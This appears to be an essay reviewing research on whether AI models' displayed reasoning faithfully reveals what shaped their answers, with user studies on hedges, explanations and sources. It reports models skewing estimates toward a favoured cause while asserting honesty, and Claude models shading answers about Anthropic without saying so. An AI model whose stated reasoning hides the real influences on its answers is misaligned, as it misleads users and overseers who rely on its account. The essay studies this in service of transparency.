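Planted hints have become less useful for testing because recent models often ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for influences from the models' own preferences. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user had a bet with a friend. In one version, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. The other version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time.

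Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Gemini's reasoning often included statements that it was aiming for the good cause, while Claude models' reasoning more often contained assurances that the estimate was honest. In one example from Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. The estimate in the displayed reasoning fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances of honesty. That sequence might have made a careful reader suspicious, but only if the reader didn't take the assurances at face value.

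Nobody can tell from a single estimate whether the bet affected it, so Betley and colleagues could only work out how many estimates it must have affected. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side. Unaffected estimates split evenly, so the 10 on the other side are matched by 10 unaffected ones on the good side, and the remaining 80 must be affected. If the model disclosed the influence in its reasoning for 30 of the 90, it failed to disclose it for at least 50 affected estimates.

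In a more realistic test, users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that they might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that it had changed the estimate. Like the Wisconsin court's caution about minorities, this caveat doesn't tell readers in which direction or by how much the answer may be off, so they can't correct for it.

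Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence on its answer also depends on where the model found the information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, for example before a question about a county's vote on resettling refugees. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were returned by a tool, as when an assistant searches someone's email. When the answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, the reasoning stated this less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Such statements were also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw messages than when it got a plain summary.

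Some of the reasoning may have left out the clue because the clue didn't affect the answer. Answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, and each preference had two opposite sides, so a model that ignored the clue could have matched it about half the time. Even so, a person whose assistant reads her email shouldn't assume that its reasoning will include what it found there.

Asking models to disclose more did not reliably help. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in disclosure between clues in the user's message and clues from tools for only seven of the 15 models, sometimes just because disclosure of clues in the message got worse. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

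Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The arguments for the two answers can't both be sound, but a user who asks only one of the questions can't notice the contradiction.

### What developers display

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. DeepSeek R1 makes its full reasoning available. A notice for DeepSeek R1 users would need to explain that the reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. A notice for users of the other companies' products would also need to explain that they appear to be reading a summary of the reasoning.

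A summary can add claims as well as omit them. Betley and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8's summaries with its full reasoning about the bets. The full text almost never acknowledged the donation's influence. The summaries acknowledged it more often, probably because they sometimes left out the assurances of honesty and sometimes named the threshold as a cause when the original had not. This made them less accurate as summaries but closer to what had influenced the estimates. A reader who saw the label "summary" would expect missing detail, but would be unlikely to guess that a stated cause might be missing from the original.

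Anthropic also reports on the faithfulness of reasoning in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. According to Betley and colleagues, recent cards describe faithfulness as high overall, with exceptions that concern models' awareness of graders and tests. Betley and colleagues nevertheless found unfaithful reasoning from the same models in most of their own tests. Both findings can be right, because each holds for the situations tested. A system card has the same drawback as a fact sheet for SHAP, since someone reading a chatbot's reasoning is unlikely to have it open. A notice beside the reasoning would reach that reader but would have to be much shorter.

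### Hedges about the answer

The best evidence on short notices from chatbots concerns notices about their answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

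| | No AI | AI without hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with having the AI never hedge. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either measure, but the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that saying "I" makes a hedge more effective. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

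The researchers had added the hedges at random, so, like the Wisconsin warning, the hedges didn't show people which answers to doubt. They may have helped because people could look things up. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. But they were about equally accurate on both (75.7% and 73.6%), so the hedges may have made them more careful in general.

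### Reasons, sources and displayed reasoning

In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 308 people answers from an invented model called Theta, with or without a supporting explanation and links to sources. The experiment used questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
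| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. In one explanation, more than two-thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is only about half. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

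Palod and colleagues studied reasoning from DeepSeek R1. They gave hard science and maths problems to people who had finished high school and probably couldn't solve them, and asked whether the AI's answers were right. Half of the answers were. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
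| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw none, and they accepted more right ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with two-sided arguments. The benefit of two-sided arguments is also uncertain. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, the drop in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans* (2024), found that showing both sides reduced over-reliance but worked no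 better than a search engine.

Participants rated whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument was rated highest, at 83%, and the full reasoning lowest, at 56.5%. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided argument after R1 answered. This suggests, though the inference is outside the study's scope, that people were most satisfied with the text that had the least to do with how the answer came about.

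Other studies likewise found that a display can change people's impressions without improving their judgments:

- *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewrote reasoning about maths problems for lay readers. They found it more useful and easier to use, but judged the answers no more accurately.
- *PaperTrail* (2026) matched a model's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. This lowered people's trust in the model, but their reliance didn't change significantly.
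- *Watching AI Think* (2026) gave a chatbot short "thinking" messages that emphasised either emotional support or expertise. The messages changed how empathetic, warm and competent people found it.

None of these experiments tested a caveat about the explanation. The hedges and the counterarguments in Palod and colleagues' study were caveats about the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closer because it varied the errors and the confident tone of the displayed reasoning, but a change of tone doesn't tell readers that the reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer.

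### A notice beside the reasoning

Suppose Ines asks an assistant that can read her email whether to take the better-paid job. Her emails are full of complaints about her manager. The assistant recommends leaving, and the reasoning on her screen mentions only the salary. A notice could read:

> This is a summary of text that the model wrote before it answered. It may leave out things that affected the answer, including anything in your email. You can test whether your email mattered by turning off the model's access to it and asking again several times.

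Researchers could test the notice by showing people the same reasoning with and without it. They would need to ask people both what had influenced the answer and whether the answer was good, because a reader might correctly stop treating the reasoning as a full account and still follow sound advice. Some of the answers should actually depend on the email, and others should not.

The assistant could also run this check for Ines. It might report that it recommended the new job in nine of ten runs with her email and in four of ten without it. She would then have evidence from changing the input, which doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. The check would take 20 runs and test only the email, so it would miss any other influence.
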